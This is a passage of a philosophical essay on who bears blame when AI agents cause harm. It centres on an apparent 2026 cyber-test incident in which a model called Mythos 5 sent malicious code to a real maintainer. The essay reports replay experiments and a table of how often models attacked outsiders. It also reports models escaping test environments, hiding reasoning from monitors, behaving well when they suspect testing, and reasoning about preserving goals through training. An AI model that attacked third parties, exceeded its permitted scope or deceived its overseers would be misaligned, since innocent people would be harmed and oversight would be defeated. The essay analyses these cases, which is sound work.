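The table assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. If it lowered the chance only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500, it would reduce the expected loss by about $33 million, and the formula would no longer require it.

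The first difficulty is that nobody knows P. In this example the verdict changes at 1 in 2,000, and no one can measure the chance of an unprecedented accident precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that. Porter observes that even regulators struggle to put probabilities on harm from autonomous systems. The verdict also depends on the period P covers. A chance of 1 in 10,000 per week comes to about 1 in 190 over a year, so if $50 million buys a year's protection, the expected loss to compare it with is more than $500 million, rather than $10 million.

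Estimates of expected loss also tend to be too low. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how organisations multiply together the small failure probabilities of separate components and then ignore the tiny result. For instance, a developer might have three safeguards against a $100 billion disaster, each of which fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million, and the expected loss is $100,000. But a model that can tell when people are watching it might defeat all three in the same way. The true chance could then be close to one in a hundred, and the expected loss close to $1 billion.

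The second difficulty is that L may be larger than everything the company owns. A company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so at a chance of 1 in 1,000 its own expected loss is at most $20 million. A purely self-interested board would not spend $50 million to avoid it. As a moral standard, the formula counts the whole $100 billion, whoever would bear it. The formula also requires a price for every loss, and some losses, such as the deaths of a large part of humanity, don't have one.

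The third is that the formula ignores who takes the risk and who gains. It gives the same answer for a climber who hires a guide and for a stranger under the cliff. The hospital's patients never agreed to be part of a cyber test, and any benefit to them from safer AI would be remote. Porter thinks a risk assessment should consider whether the people exposed to the risk benefit, and whether it falls on them fairly. In one of Porter's examples, a self-driving car is slow to notice a child because her dark skin doesn't stand out against the shadows on the road. The car's average accident rate could look excellent without revealing this problem.

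The formula is therefore more useful for finding fault than for ruling it out. A developer has little defence if it skips a precaution that the formula requires even on optimistic figures. But it may still have wronged the people it put at risk even if it meets the formula's standard on its own estimates.

### Blame for what one should have known

The formula applies whether or not anybody at the company noticed the danger. Rosen would object to blaming people on that basis, and Michael Zimmerman had already given the main argument in 1997. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains it with an example. John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a button on the wall that he takes for a light switch. It starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John didn't know what the button did, so he is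 to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. He can't choose his beliefs at will, so any blame for not knowing must be for something he did earlier, such as throwing away the instruction booklet unread. But he is to blame for that only if he knew it was wrong. If he didn't, we have to look for an even earlier act that explains that ignorance. The search can end only with an act that John knew was wrong, all things considered, when he did it.

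At an AI company, the same search might find that the engineers never checked whether the model would deceive strangers because the test plan didn't mention it. The employee who wrote the plan had adapted it from one for weaker models because nobody had told her how different the new model was. Her manager had meant to tell her but forgot. Everyone was slightly careless, but because nobody thought they were doing wrong, Zimmerman and Rosen would blame no one for the result.

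In *Who Knew? Responsibility Without Awareness* (2009), George Sher rejects the search for an earlier conscious choice. He describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A long dispute at the school absorbs her, and she forgets the dog without ever deciding to neglect it. Sher thinks she is still to blame, because she had the evidence she needed and her lapse came from the attitudes and dispositions that make her who she is. Rudy reaches a similar conclusion in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*. He argues that the opposing view relies on too narrow an idea of control, and that a person who had the capacity to know better can be to blame without ever consciously choosing not to know.

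Neil Levy has defended the stricter view against FitzPatrick, whose example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who believes his methods are acceptably aggressive. Levy says it is unreasonable to expect Mr Potter to reform, because nothing in his own outlook gives him a reason to. That may be right about a man who hears no reasons he can recognise, but AI companies employ people to look for reasons to worry, and these people often find them. Zimmerman's requirement that a wrongdoer be consciously aware of doing wrong has a further problem. As several critics have noticed, people could avoid blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing. Sher's side has the better argument about professionals, because finding out how their products behave is part of their job.

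Alexander Guerrero holds a third position, on which blame is easier to justify than on Rosen's and harder than on Sher's. He thinks that someone who suspects an act may well be wrong can be to blame for doing it, even if her uncertainty is not her fault. Uncertainty about whether one will harm others is a reason for restraint. This position may best fit AI developers, since many of them say they have this kind of uncertainty.

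### What developers say they know

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation and wrote that "the risks are clearly here". Such a general warning shows that a company expects some kind of trouble, but not that anyone expected a model to lie to a software maintainer.

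The evidence became much more specific during the summer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described how OpenAI's agents had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how Anthropic and Meta had seen models escape from test environments. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Since then, leading developers have been unable to say that they had never heard of a model attacking outsiders during a test.

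Developers' assessments of their own models add to this. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. By September it had decided that Astra had reached the "critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that performed noticeably better on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) noted that staff were already using it heavily for coding and other work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position was that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed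 the safeguards in the report.

Some insiders express more concern than these documents do. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted one as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Two months later, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

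This is good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but weaker evidence of how common they are, because worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter and "many" is imprecise. The sources also disagreed, with some thinking the problem could be fixed and others wanting the companies to stop training new models. Sceptics may suspect that the public warnings are partly a way of advertising how powerful the products are. If so, the warnings are weaker evidence of what executives believe, but an executive who has publicly warned of a danger can hardly claim later that nobody could have known about it.

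Mythos 5 acted in late July, and most of the specific evidence came out within days of that or afterwards, so the public record only weakly supports the charge that Anthropic foresaw this kind of attack when it trained the model. There is more support for the charge that a company whose models could already break into networks should have tested for such attacks.

### Does awareness make a developer reckless?

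Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk without a good enough reason. Risk reports and public warnings can show only that a developer knew of the risk. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation kills one person in fifty knows the danger, but nobody calls her reckless if the operation is worth it and the patient agrees. OpenAI was responding to a known risk when it decided to slow Astra and restrict its strongest abilities, so anyone who accuses it of recklessness would have to argue that this response was inadequate.

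For Rosen, knowing the risk would not be enough to make someone blameworthy. A chief executive who sees the danger but sincerely concludes that releasing the model is right does not believe he is doing wrong, so he has an excuse unless his mistake goes back to something he did knowing it was wrong. This is hard to accept, because a man who races through a village sincerely thinking that his appointment matters more than the pedestrians' safety is reckless, and his sincerity, if anything, makes it worse.

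The people in a company who understand a risk may not be the ones who decide what to do about it. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. If that is true, the executives may be merely negligent. Kroll and colleagues recall that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal might fail, but the organisation never put their knowledge together. Executives who suspect bad news and arrange not to hear it, however, are more than negligent, because they have made a knowing choice, and blame can trace back to that choice. How much of that blame the employees below them share remains an open question.

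Developers who have said they know about a risk can't plead ignorance if it causes harm. They need a justification for the risk or some reason why the harm was not their doing. But stating that they knew doesn't by itself turn negligence into recklessness.

### Three defences

**The benefits outweigh the risk.** Krook imagines an AI agent that helps to cure cancer but does some minor harm. He distrusts this argument because it is close to saying that the end justifies the means, and because developers who confidently predict the benefits tend to claim that nobody could have predicted the harm. The second reason is a good one. He also argues that AI executives who say AI may end the world have admitted that the harms outweigh the benefits. This goes too far, because they can call a disaster possible without thinking it likely.

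A bigger problem is that the defence often compares the wrong things. The cure for cancer would justify doing without $50 million of monitoring only if the monitoring put the cure at risk. If the company can have both, the cure's value is irrelevant to whether it should have paid for the monitoring. The model's full benefits count only when the precaution is never to release it. A six-month delay loses only six months of benefits, though that may be a great deal if the model is saving lives. Even large total benefits leave open Porter's question of whether the people at risk are among those who gain. The claim that a rival would have released a similar model anyway is a different defence with its own problems.

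**The industry's standards were met.** English courts have long accepted that a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion approves of what she did and the practice withstands logical scrutiny. Krook expects AI developers to use this defence as common practices develop for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Following such practices does show some concern for safety. But live internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests until July, and it was still unsafe. Judge Hand dealt with the same problem in 1932, in a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but he ruled that a whole trade can fall behind what care requires.

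Companies can also meet a standard without meeting its purpose. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing argued to regulators that a new system in its 737 MAX 8 had already worked well in a military tanker. The 737 version differed in important ways, the pilots didn't know this, and a series of fatal crashes followed. An AI company that relies on an earlier model's good record to defend a more capable one makes a similar argument.

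**Someone else's act intervened.** Users sometimes jailbreak a model, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions. The developer may then argue that the user's act broke the connection between the developer's conduct and the harm. Krook would allow this defence only for sophisticated attacks on a model with proper safeguards, since otherwise a company could build weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them. Morally, too, someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can't blame the child who picks it up, because that risk is what made leaving it there dangerous.

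In the hospital case, the maintainer's approval came between Mythos 5's attack and the deaths. This is a weak defence for Anthropic, because such an attack exploits tired maintainers. AISI's settings are a better defence, since Anthropic did not choose them or run the test. But the developers had allowed AISI to turn the filters off so that it could see what the model would do without them. Anthropic could also argue that the model's own decisions intervened. That defence would be strong if a human employee had written the malicious code against instructions. Whether it has any force here depends on whether Mythos 5 can be responsible for what it does.

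### Deployers and testers

Deployers usually know less than the developer about the model but more about the setting where it will be used. A bank knows what an error in a mortgage application costs, and it decides whether an agent can approve loans or only draft letters. It can fairly rely on what the developer tells it, so a developer that hides a known weakness takes on most of the blame for the resulting harm. The bank can't use that excuse if it ignores problems it sees itself. Kroll and colleagues mention the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were so confident in its design that they discounted repeated incidents.

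Users are often in an even weaker position. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* calls the user the most obvious culprit, whether a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or a person in a self-driving car, because both know roughly what can go wrong. That seems right about the commander, but it is harsh on the passenger, who may have bought an approved car trusting the manufacturer's assurances. Porter imagines a passenger whose car prompts her to take over too late to avoid hitting a child. Krook thinks users can foresee the ordinary steps of a task they set, such as sending an email, but not every decision an agent makes along the way. Users will have fewer excuses as the dangers of agents become common knowledge.

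Testers have an unusual defence, because nobody can blame them for not already knowing what the test was meant to find out. They also take risks for the public's benefit, and without them developers would unknowingly release dangerous models. But testers choose models because they may be dangerous, and often remove the safeguards, so their main duty is to keep the danger contained. The Hand formula counts fairly strongly against AISI here. Restricting internet access would have made the tests somewhat less realistic, but AISI did restrict it after July, so it could evidently bear the burden. Its best reply is that before July an attack on a stranger looked very unlikely, though its admission that it was slow to revisit its judgement of the risk weakens that reply.

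Developers are often also deployers and testers. In reply to the reports of staff concern, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Withholding a model from the public therefore doesn't end the developer's responsibility if hundreds of employees use it every day. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, OpenAI had trained and deployed them and designed the test conditions, so it could not blame another organisation's decisions.

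## The view that AI systems can be responsible themselves

If an employee attacks a stranger's computer to finish a job, people may criticise the company, but most will blame the employee first. Whether anyone could blame Mythos 5 in the same way depends on what sort of thing it is. Hardly any philosophers believe that today's AI systems deserve blame as fully as adults do. More believe that a machine could in principle, and some think current systems already meet part of the standard.

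### Free will as the best explanation

Many philosophers regard free will as a precondition of responsibility, and machines have usually seemed poor candidates for it. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that they are better candidates than they look. On his account, an entity has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
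- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult signing a contract normally meets all three conditions, but a sleepwalker doesn't. List doesn't require the power to break the laws of nature or control over everything that shaped one's character. Sceptics often demand these powers, though judges don't ask whether a defendant had them.

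The third condition is the most technical. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. List's example is raising his arm to vote in a committee. He wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote yes, but with that intention he would have raised it even if a few of his neurons had fired differently. The exact state of his brain is therefore too specific to be what made the difference.

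A computer may seem unable to meet the second condition, since each step of a program can determine the next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose we know that a customer in a café is hungry and likes both soup and salad. That description doesn't settle which she will order, even if a complete description of her atoms would. List thinks choice belongs to the level at which we describe people and machines as agents.

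To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List adapts Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat something as an agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. List also requires that describing the system as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour better than a description without choices. We could say a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees and "believes" it is 18, but a wiring diagram explains the heating more simply. Similarly, we can describe a chess computer as a rule that assigns a move to each position. But we have no workable way to explain people's behaviour without talking about what they want and think.

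In 2025 the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied this test to agents built on language models. Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?* describes his two examples. One is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft by setting itself goals, breaking them into plans and adjusting the plans to what happens. The other is Spitenik, an invented assassin drone with abilities like those of existing unmanned aircraft. Martela concludes that the only workable way to explain how either behaves is to assume it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this "functional free will" and doesn't take it to imply consciousness.

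Mythos 5 passes at least as easily. Listing the arithmetic the model performed would not usefully explain the July run. The natural explanation is that it was trying to get the protected data, couldn't find another route and turned to the maintainer as a way in. It could have reported that it was stuck. Sven Nyholm has objected that such systems act only when people start them, so we should see their actions as a collaboration between human and machine, with the human in charge. List replies that a system may make real choices while it is active and none in between, a bit like a hibernating animal.

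Awkwardly, the test makes free will depend partly on how hard a system is to understand. If the chess computer ran on a large neural network, no short rule would describe it, and "it wants to win" might be the best explanation anyone had. The computer would then lose its free will if researchers found a better account of the network. List could reply that a good low-level account doesn't replace the high-level one, just as neuroscience hasn't replaced talk of people's intentions. But that reply makes it less clear why the original chess computer failed the test.

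### What free will leaves out

Neither List nor Martela thinks free will is enough for responsibility. A dog that steals a sausage may well meet all three conditions for free will, but nobody holds it morally responsible. List says that responsibility also requires moral agency, which includes a capacity to think in moral terms. He expects that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for it.

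*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* objects that List has described only functional autonomy, the flexible pursuit of fixed goals. Free will in the stronger sense would require the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. It also warns that developers could use List's conclusion to say "the system decided, not us". But the conclusion wouldn't clear them, just as a doorman's free will doesn't clear the bar owner who hired him knowing he was violent.

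In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders tried to define moral agency without appealing to mental states. They count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules that govern how its state changes. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. Search-and-rescue dogs qualify because they do good, whether or not they understand it. Floridi and Sanders call such agents accountable but not responsible, meaning that people may correct, disconnect or delete them, but praise and blame are inappropriate.

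This matches what companies do with a model that misbehaves. However, "accountable" means much less here than it did for Watson, since nobody expects a rescue dog to justify itself. Floridi and Sanders give a good reason to act on the machine directly as well as on its makers, but no reason to think the machine deserves anything.

### Commitment and meaning

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not the right kind of thing to hold responsible. The argument concerns transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and has five steps:

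1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and can't take their actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

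The first premise is plausible. Someone who deliberately lies has taken a stand that others can ask her to defend or take back, while someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not. But it is debatable what a commitment is. Keshet treats making one as a capacity that a system has or lacks, whereas Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, treats it as a standing within a social practice. On that view, I am committed to what I say because other people can challenge it, penalise me and stop taking my word, and no test of a model's abilities could show that it had this standing. Fenoglio therefore denies that responsibility can pass to present systems, but leaves open whether future institutions could give machines a place in the practice.

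Intrinsic intentionality, in the second premise, means that a state is about something for the system itself, not just for whoever interprets it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. When a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog.

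Companies are a problem for this premise. They make promises, sign contracts and apologise, and many people think a company can deserve blame separately from its staff. List points out that his three conditions fit companies about as well as they fit AI. Yet it would be strange to say that a company's plans mean something to it in the way the woman's thought means something to her. Keshet could reply that a company gets its understanding from the people in it, or that only those people are ever responsible, but he would have to defend one of these answers.

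The third premise is mostly a definition, and the conclusion follows without it. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, which Keshet supports by describing how a language model writes. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. List would agree, because he looks for choice in the agent's goals rather than in randomness.

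Keshet also relies on how developers train these systems. He says the models learn to predict human text, and that training doesn't involve sampling from them. The objective therefore rewards statistical patterns in language, regardless of meaning or truth.

### Agents that learn from their own attempts

Keshet's account covers only the first stage of training a present-day agent. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes a later stage in which the model attempts tasks on a massive scale and learns from those attempts by reinforcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how its successor attempted tasks in simulated workspaces, with a method that could train on one attempt at a time. The model produces these attempts by sampling, so Keshet's account is wrong about agents of this kind.

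The correction matters because the reward can now depend on facts. A program that tries to open a missing file will crash, however plausible the code looks. Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an internal state can acquire a meaning of its own when learning gives it control over behaviour because it indicates something about the world. If reinforcement gives an agent an internal state that tracks whether a file exists, and the state guides the agent because it tracks this, then by Dretske's standard it has a meaning that doesn't depend on a human reader.

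Many philosophers reject Dretske's theory, and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a flat might also meet its conditions. Keshet could add that developers still choose the reward. So reinforcement learning removes much of his evidence for the fourth premise, but it doesn't show that the premise is false.

There is also new evidence on whether models can regard their actions as their own. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, report that the model occasionally considered, unprompted, how training on its present actions would affect later models. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely in future, or its reasoning turned to what kind of agent it wanted to be. Højmark and Newman think this most likely grew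 out of reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. Their main concern is that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve those goals by behaving well in training.

The finding matters for Keshet's argument because he holds that a model's outputs involve no self-reference, and these outputs plainly involve some. They also look a little like what people do when they form their own characters by thinking about what they will become if they keep doing something.

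This evidence is limited, because Højmark and Newman saw the reasoning only occasionally and a model can write about itself without understanding itself. The research that Fenoglio reviews is mixed. Models trained to have a habit can sometimes describe it when asked, and some can partly recognise their own writing, but their reports about their internal states are unreliable. OpenAI found that, by the end of reinforcement training for capabilities, a model's reasoning about tests and rewards could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was in training. It would be difficult to hold a person responsible for anything if her view of her own situation were that unclear.

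### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Keshet also bases the fourth premise on the claim that models follow statistical correlations and don't respond to reasons. This can be checked using Fischer and Ravizza's account, in which responding to reasons depends on how the process behind an act would behave if the reasons were different, regardless of what the process is made of.

The replays of the July incident come close to such a check. During long tasks, a model's history is periodically condensed into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.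 In some trials they let the model carry on, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In others they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

Mythos 5's answers improved as the summary included more clarifications. With about four, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its behaviour didn't improve, and with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

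On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Mythos 5 appears blameworthy. Its answers followed the evidence in a regular, intelligible way and included a moral reason, so it seems to have recognised that reason. It could also react to a reason, since it stopped in 22 of the 25 runs with the explicit instruction, and the account requires no more reactivity than that. A person who matched this description would be weak-willed or callous, and we would blame her.

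There are two reasons for doubt. First, Fischer and Ravizza's account concerns the process that actually produced the act, and the process that answers a question may differ from the one that pursues a goal over hundreds of steps. The investigators suspect that alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Second, depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, there is little evidence that the process behind the attack had recognised the moral reason.

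The other doubt is that Mythos 5 was responding to orders. It usually stopped for a direct prohibition but not for the information that it was attacking a real person, which should be enough to stop a moral agent. Mele's agoraphobic is selective in a similar way: he would leave his house for a fire but not for his daughter's wedding.

Other models did better. The investigators also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios in which attacking an outsider was a tempting way to finish a cybersecurity task. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

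| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
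| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect record in this test, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. Opus 5 called one such attack "categorically out of scope and not something I will do", which is at least the right kind of reason, but nobody can be sure that the reasons models write down are the ones that determine what they do. Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so they may have behaved well because they thought they were being watched. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is even harder to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

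The replays also weaken the excuse that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who would have done the same thing with full knowledge. In List's terms, the belief doesn't seem to have made the difference, because Mythos 5 still attacked when it had better information. However, when the investigators asked about the maintainer after every step, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, so the belief may have followed the attack instead of causing it.

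### Feeling, guilt and punishment

Someone who knows that an act will hurt a stranger, and says so when asked, but does it anyway sounds like a psychopath. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are responsible. Neil Levy has argued that they are not, because they don't really grasp the difference between a moral wrong and a broken convention. Philosophers who think moral understanding requires feeling make a similar claim about machines. Someone who had never felt pain could learn that people avoid it and still miss what is bad about it. Likewise, a system without feelings might assign a number to each of its values, but none of them would matter to it. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* concludes that a system that can't feel guilt or pride can't be meaningfully responsible.

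It is unclear how much feeling responsibility requires. A surgeon who has never had a kidney stone understands well enough why she shouldn't cause one, though she has had other pains to compare it with. The objection also assumes that AI systems feel nothing. That may well be true, but there is no agreed way to test it, so anyone who relies on this objection should be less certain that AI systems lack feeling than that thermostats do.

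Sparrow objected that a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. This doesn't show that it can't be blamed, since a murderer who dies the same night escapes punishment but is still guilty. Andreas Brekke Carlsson's *Blameworthiness as Deserved Guilt* (2017) suggests a stronger form of the objection. It argues that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty. If that is right and Mythos 5 can't feel guilt, then it can't be blameworthy.

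Watson's attributability would still apply even then. If a model keeps making the same attack across 25 runs, against the evidence, it shows a stable disposition, which we can criticise without wanting anything to suffer. Attributability seems to be the most that the evidence supports for present systems.

### Does having a designer excuse an agent?

Even if a future system clearly met every condition described so far, some people would still think it unfair to blame the system, because a company made it what it is. Robert Kane's theory of free will supports this view, since it requires free agents to be the ultimate source of their own goals. Philosophers have tested this idea for decades by imagining humans who were designed by someone else.

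Derk Pereboom's *Living Without Free Will* (2001) has the best-known series. Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and the story comes in four versions:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly, and make him reason selfishly at the time.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and then left him alone.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist.
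4. Plum had a normal upbringing, but in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything people do.

In each version, Plum acts on desires he endorses, and he would have acted differently if he had seen strong enough reasons to, so he seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility. Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in the first version, and challenges us to find a difference between each version and the next that could make him responsible. If there is none, Plum is not to blame in the fourth version either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

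Alfred Mele reaches the same point more quickly in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). In a deterministic world, a goddess called Diana assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, atom by atom. She wants a certain event to happen thirty years later, and she has worked out that this zygote will become Ernie, a thoughtful, self-controlled man who will decide to bring it about. If Ernie isn't responsible, and his origin doesn't differ from other people's in any way that matters, then nobody in that world is responsible. Mele presents the argument without committing to its conclusion.

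Michael McKenna replied to Pereboom in 2008 by starting from the fourth version of the case instead of the first. At the start of the debate, nobody is entitled to assume that the ordinary Plum in that version is blameless, because that is the question at issue. If the versions don't differ in any way that matters, we shouldn't be sure that Plum is blameless in the first version either. McKenna admits that this is uncomfortable, but concluding that no one is ever to blame is uncomfortable too.

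A trained model resembles Plum in the second and third versions of Pereboom's case, but neither side treats machines as special. On Pereboom's view, the model is excused along with its engineers, its executives and everybody else, while on McKenna's, having a designer excuses no one. Anyone who excuses Mythos 5 because Anthropic shaped it, but still blames people at Anthropic, has to explain why being designed excuses an agent when being shaped by genes and upbringing does not.

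It would be strange if Ernie's blame depended on whether a goddess had planned the result, even though a designer's intention is the obvious explanation. If a bolt of lightning had put his atoms together in exactly the same way, he would have the same thoughts and make the same decision for the same reasons.

A better explanation is their different histories. Fischer and Ravizza hold that to be responsible, people must come to own the way they make decisions. Ernie has had thirty years to see himself as the source of his actions and to learn what others resent and appreciate. Mythos 5 had nothing like that before its release. If this lack of history is what exempts it, a system that kept its memories for years and changed in response to criticism might not be exempt.

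### Makers and parents

Diana is responsible for what Ernie does, whether or not he is too, because she planned it. Anthropic didn't plan the attack on the maintainer, so a parent is a closer comparison. Sparrow compared programmers to parents to argue that they aren't to blame, but Martela uses the comparison to argue that developers need to know some moral philosophy. He thinks AI is getting close to being an adult, and that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct it.

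Parents are responsible for much of what a toddler does and very little of what a thirty-year-old does. Responsibility shifts gradually to children as they learn to judge for themselves and to reject some of what they were taught. An AI model can be as capable as an adult when it is released, without having had those years of growing up.

Developers also have more power over their models than parents have over their children. A developer can put a model through thousands of simulated emergencies before release, adjust its character and start again, and can often withdraw the model afterwards. A fault in one model can also appear in every copy. Developers do have one excuse that parents lack, which is inexperience. People have always raised children, while developers have had only a few years to learn what goes wrong with AI agents, though this is a weaker excuse for releasing agents too quickly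 than for making mistakes.

### Giving AI systems duties for practical reasons

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, would set most of these questions aside. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical purposes, and think societies can confer some of these without the others. A society could make an AI system liable to penalties without giving it a vote, or let it sign contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

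Leibo and colleagues take ships as their model. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship, which nobody believes is conscious, and sell it to pay for damage. This is useful when the owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The AI counterpart is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it causes harm, a court could seize its money or shut down its software. Leibo and colleagues expect such ownerless agents to become common, so they don't think requiring every AI system to have a registered owner would be enough.

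Penalties of this kind don't require the AI to have feelings. They can deter other agents, take a faulty one out of service or correct its behaviour, and they might satisfy some of the human wish for justice that worried Danaher. They might work better than moral appeals on a model like Mythos 5, which in the tests reacted more readily to obstacles and orders than to a stranger's interests.

Sanctions require a fixed target. People can't easily change their bodies to escape a fine, but an AI agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials. The target would already have been unclear in July. Anthropic counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise. The offender could be each of those nine runs, which are over, or the model as a whole, which stayed within bounds in the other 34. Leibo and colleagues suggest giving agents permanent digital identities with money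 staked on them, or defining each agent by its role and its supervisors.

Leibo and colleagues hold that social agreement creates both moral and legal persons. Fenoglio's account of commitment suggests a similar view, though Fenoglio doesn't think present systems have any such standing. Philosophers who tie responsibility to an agent's capacities would answer that a court can't make a ship blameworthy by making it pay damages.

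The more practical worry is that companies would use AI systems to avoid liability. Leibo and colleagues borrow from Roman law, which let an owner give a slave a separate fund to do business with and limited the owner's liability to the value of the fund. They propose something similar for AI agents, in the form of registered capital or insurance. If a company gave an agent a fund of $1 million and the agent caused $50 million of damage, a cap like the Roman one would leave the victims $49 million short. Such a cap would also give the company a reason to assign its riskiest work to the agents with the smallest funds.

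Leibo and colleagues also see a danger in not holding AI agents liable. Owners may already escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what their agent did, and a liable agent would at least give victims someone to pursue. That is a good argument when the owner is dead or untraceable, but after the July incident Anthropic and AISI were easy to find, and a penalty on Mythos 5 would mainly have given them a convenient culprit. Deleting one copy of a model also costs its owner almost nothing, so it wouldn't put pressure on the owner the way arresting a valuable ship does.

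## The view that society is responsible

Anthropic could train Mythos 5 because investors paid for it, customers bought its earlier models and governments allowed it. Some people therefore hold society responsible for what advanced AI does, rather than the developer or the AI system. Matthias similarly remarked that society chooses to use risky technology and spreads its cost through taxes and insurance.

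If the hospital in the invented case were public, taxpayers would pay to treat its poisoned patients. Paying wouldn't make them blameworthy, just as a careful driver isn't to blame for the crashes her insurance premiums help to pay for. It is also unclear who in society chose, because "society" can mean a government, a public that can act through its government, or a mass of users, investors and voters who have never organised. These groups differ greatly in what they can know and control.

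### Governments

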